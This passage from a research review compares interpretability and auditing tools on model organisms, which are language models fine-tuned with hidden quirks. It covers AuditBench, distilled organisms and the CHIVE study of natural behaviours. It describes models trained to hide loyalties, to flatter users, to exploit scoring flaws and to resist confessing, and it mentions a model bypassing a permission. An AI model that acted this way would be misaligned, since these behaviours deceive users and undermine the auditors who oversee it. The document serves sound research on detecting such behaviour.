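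The researchers also used steering, activation oracles, and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that accounts for changes in how a model represents things across layers. Integrated models were usually the hardest or second hardest to read with steering and activation oracles on both architectures. Italian food was an exception with the logit lens. Otherwise, the ranking of the methods varied between quirks and sometimes between architectures. Generating new submarine data with a different procedure also made the quirk generally harder to read, although the models expressed it about as often.

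Szablewski and colleagues trained the OLMo cake models with three different orderings of the training data, and each method's results were similar across the three. This suggests that the differences between methods aren't due to chance. However, the tools did poorly on most of the cake models, so their scores had little room to vary. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the test with a more readable quirk.

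They also ran a negative control, scoring each family's activation oracle results as if the models had another family's quirk. At one layer, the estimated upper limit for such false matches was between 2.7% and 6.4%, almost entirely because of a single prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines. At the other layer, it was zero. A sparse autoencoder did much worse on this kind of check. Only one of twelve Gemma models scored above the level expected from noise, so the researchers left sparse autoencoders out of their main results.

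### Passing a quirk from one model to another

The hardest organisms to read came from distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues had each organism answer prompts from its quirk's training data, then trained a clean model of the other architecture on the answers. They made 96 students, a few of them from teachers that were only prompted to show the quirk. Teacher and student always had different architectures because a model can pass traits to a close relative through text that seems unrelated to those traits.

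Investigators using activation oracles identified the students' quirks 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained organisms. The researchers had matched the students to their teachers' rates of quirk expression. Results varied a lot depending on how the teacher was trained.

| Teacher's training | Average success with its students |
|---|---|
| DPO, including integrated DPO | 5.6% |
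| Synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Demonstrations | 28.9% |

For comparison, integrated organisms averaged 10.8%. Students of ordinary DPO teachers were harder still, at 6.0%, and training them takes far less computing power than repeating OLMo's preference training.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary organisms are readable partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student is never trained on that data, only on the teacher's answers, which show the quirk in the teacher's usual style. This explanation fits the evidence that style and subject leave traces of their own, but it is incomplete. Students whose teachers had only an instruction were fairly easy to read, although they too were trained on a model's ordinary answers. However, those students also showed their quirks more often on unrelated prompts, which may have made them easier to read.

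A low score doesn't show that an organism is realistic, because nobody knows how readable a natural quirk of the same strength would be. Distilled organisms also copy the habits of a different model, which is not how most natural quirks arise. The argument for integrated organisms is that their training resembles ordinary training, and it would be just as strong if they had turned out easy to read. Distilled organisms are better seen as a low-effort way to include faint cases in a benchmark.

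### Why mixing in other data had no consistent effect

Szablewski and colleagues compared eight pairs of OLMo models, with one model in each pair trained with unrelated data mixed in and the other without. Mixing made the quirk substantially harder for activation oracles to identify in two pairs, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. This seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues' earlier finding that even a small amount of unrelated text greatly weakened the trace.

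One reason may be that the false belief in Minder and colleagues' experiment weakened along with the trace, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk constant, which sometimes took more quirk data. Their mixed DPO model for cakes was trained on about 6,750 quirk examples, two and a half times as many as the unmixed one, and the extra training could have restored the trace. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Minder and colleagues added chat data to bad advice, the trace weakened but misalignment hardly fell.

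The studies also used different tools. Logit lens scores, the closest match to the token lists in the earlier study, did tend to fall with mixing, and the inconsistency was mainly in the activation oracle results. The new organisms were also trained on far less data, usually a few hundred to a few thousand examples compared with 40,000 documents, so mixing may have had less of a trace to remove.

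Some of the pairs differ in more than whether their training data was mixed. For Italian food, the unmixed DPO model was trained at a tenth of the mixed model's learning rate, on ten times as many examples and in larger batches. The dataset that supplied most of the unrelated conversations was about 36% duplicates, which may have made it less effective at diluting the rest. The results are good evidence that a mixed organism isn't necessarily a harder test, but they don't show that mixing has no effect when everything else stays the same.

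### Matching on the strength of a behaviour

Like damage, the strength of a quirk is a consequence of training that may affect what the tools find:

training method → strength of quirk → readability

Equalising the strength therefore removes one of the ways the training method affects readability. Whether that is a mistake again depends on the question.

Someone testing a tool usually wants to know how well it works on models that behave alike, because an auditor is given a finished model that misbehaves at a certain rate and has to find out why. Matching the models' behaviour is sound for this purpose. Without it, a tool could appear to succeed by reading activations when it was only doing better on models that misbehave more. Someone deciding whether to allow a kind of training should compare the unmatched models, which show the training's full effect.

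In a study of what causes a behaviour, matching models on how strongly they show it would be overmatching, because a control fine-tune that misbehaved as much as the deviant model could not serve as a control.

Szablewski and colleagues matched their models by changing the training rather than by picking similar ones from a finished collection. This avoids much of the selection bias that comes from keeping only some of the models, but the comparison then measures the effect of a whole training recipe, including the amount of training it took to reach the target. The integrated submarine model for OLMo trained on about 385,000 pairs, around 7,000 of them about submarines, while the model trained with DPO alone needed only 368 pairs, at four times the learning rate.

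Suppose documents need four times as many updates as demonstrations to produce a quirk in 30% of answers, and every update adds equally to the trace. Models trained with the same number of updates would then have equal traces but different quirk rates, while at equal quirk rates the model trained on documents would have a larger trace and be easier to read. Both results are correct, but a benchmark designer who intends to train every organism to 30% needs the comparison at equal quirk rates.

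Two models can also have equal rates but behave differently, because a model that mentions submarines once in a long answer counts the same as one that writes about nothing else. Before any quirk training, OLMo already mentioned submarines in 20.7% of its answers about military matters. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks at least match and report the rate, and suggest training each family at several levels. That would show how readability changes with strength for each method, without requiring a single level for comparison.

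### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test bed in which the training method also varies. It has 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests or a habit of flattering users. The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with demonstrations and with synthetic documents. Many of the resulting models readily admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to resist confessing, either with examples of good concealment alone or with KTO, a method that also uses confessions as examples of what to avoid. The combinations give 56 models.

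An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model with a choice of tools, then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with models trained on documents and then on good concealment, and 22.2% of the time with models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO.

How much the tools helped depended on how the model was trained. On the easiest kind of model, tools that use the model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% without extra tools to 46.9%. On the models trained with KTO, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The researchers suggest that noisy output can distract an agent from better lines of inquiry. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

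A developer who tested only the easiest kind of model would have concluded that looking inside a model helps an auditor. But Szablewski and colleagues point out that the 56 models don't all show their behaviours equally strongly, so the gap between 51.3% and 22.2% may partly reflect weaker behaviour. Every model in the set also has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates measure how often an agent identifies one, but not how often it would report one in a harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their narrow fine-tunes may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerge more diffusely. Several of the models are also damaged in ways described earlier.

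Results can change even when a second team plants the same objective. An earlier auditing game used a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this model from Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO instead of the original's mix of demonstrations and reinforcement learning. The original model revealed information about its secret in 1.2% of samples when asked to write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when asked to continue a third-person description of the assistant. Both techniques almost always failed on the replica. The replica was built differently in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the difference in results.

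### Tools tested on natural behaviours

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on real user conversations and some agent tasks, generating 30 responses to each prompt. A language model picks out unexpected behaviour, and an agent then edits the prompt to see what makes the behaviour more or less common.

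In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Its explanations usually gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. The parameter names caused this error, which fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 after the agent changed them to a and b.

The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction task. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less. Some versions of the predictor could also call a tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. All three had helped in earlier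 audits of fine-tuned models.

None of the tools helped the predictors do better than they did by reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models, with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The predictors did use the tools' outputs. In the randomNum case, one description mentioned generating a number "between min and max", which helped. But other outputs missed the relevant information or were misleading.

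Spectrum bias, where tools work on clear planted cases but fail on natural ones, may explain some of the failure, but the task also changed along with the models. In an auditing game, the task is to find what is unusual about a model, and a tool can help by bringing up a subject that never appears in the conversation. In CHIVE, the task is to judge whether a feature causes a behaviour, and both are usually visible in the conversation already. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly identified the edited feature as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

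The comparison was also harder for the tools in other ways. The predictor had to beat Opus 4.8, which read the whole conversation, whereas AuditBench's agent was a smaller model that began without knowing what to look for. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and other interventions because a predictor that could use them might run the experiment instead of predicting its result. There is also usually no starting model that lacks a natural behaviour, so the tools have no suitable baseline to subtract. In the tests by Szablewski and colleagues, activation oracles and the logit lens generally did better when they could compare two models.

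In a shorter post with the same title, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly. This doesn't reassure them much, because a tool that adds nothing when the answer is easy to check gives little reason to trust it on harder cases.

A fairer test of spectrum bias would vary the origin of the behaviour and the task separately. Researchers could give the predictor CHIVE's task on model organisms, for instance by asking whether replacing an army with a fire brigade in the prompt would stop a model from mentioning submarines. If the tools helped there, the difficulty with CHIVE would probably be that its behaviours arise naturally. Otherwise, the difficulty would lie in predicting causes from activations.

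The result bears on how companies describe their own models. Anthropic uses such tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models, and the post quotes a claim that a model viewed bypassing a permission as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought the bypass was illegitimate, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as suggestive evidence unless an experiment supports them. They also note that most of these case studies don't include what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool contributed.

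### The case for planted behaviours

Model organisms are still useful because their makers know the right answer. When a tool flags a hidden loyalty in a commercial model, there may be no way to check, and it is even harder to recognise when the tool has missed one. CHIVE avoids this problem only for questions about whether editing a prompt changes a behaviour, which it can measure for about a dollar or two per investigation. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat its written explanations as correct answers, and editing prompts could not establish that a model has no secret objective.

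Medical researchers still compare obvious cases with healthy volunteers early in a test's development. A test that can't tell these groups apart is unlikely to do better with patients whose condition is unclear, so this early study can save the cost of a larger one. Model organisms can serve the same purpose for interpretability tools, and a tool's failure on an easy organism is more informative than its success. Failures still need careful interpretation, because damage to an organism can make its behaviour harder to decode.

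The range of model organisms matters more than their number. Nobody knows which training recipe produces models most like a future misaligned one, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. A good set would include both faint and strong behaviours, and integrated and distilled models as well as ordinary fine-tunes. It also needs difficult controls, such as models trained on strange but harmless data or damaged by a high learning rate. A tool that wrongly flags these models would look excellent if the only control were the untouched starting model.

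The nearest equivalent of a clinical study would use models that had not been selected for their behaviour. A researcher could run a tool on every fine-tune uploaded to a public site in a given month and then test how each one behaves. The weakness of this design is that the later testing can reveal only the faults the researcher checks for. The testing would also have to be equally thorough for every model. Lijmer and colleagues found that diagnostic odds ratios were 2.2 times as high in studies that used a different reference test for positive and negative results (95% interval 1.5 to 3.3). An auditor who spent a week on each flagged model and an hour on each of the others would find more faults in the flagged ones even if the tool had chosen them at random.
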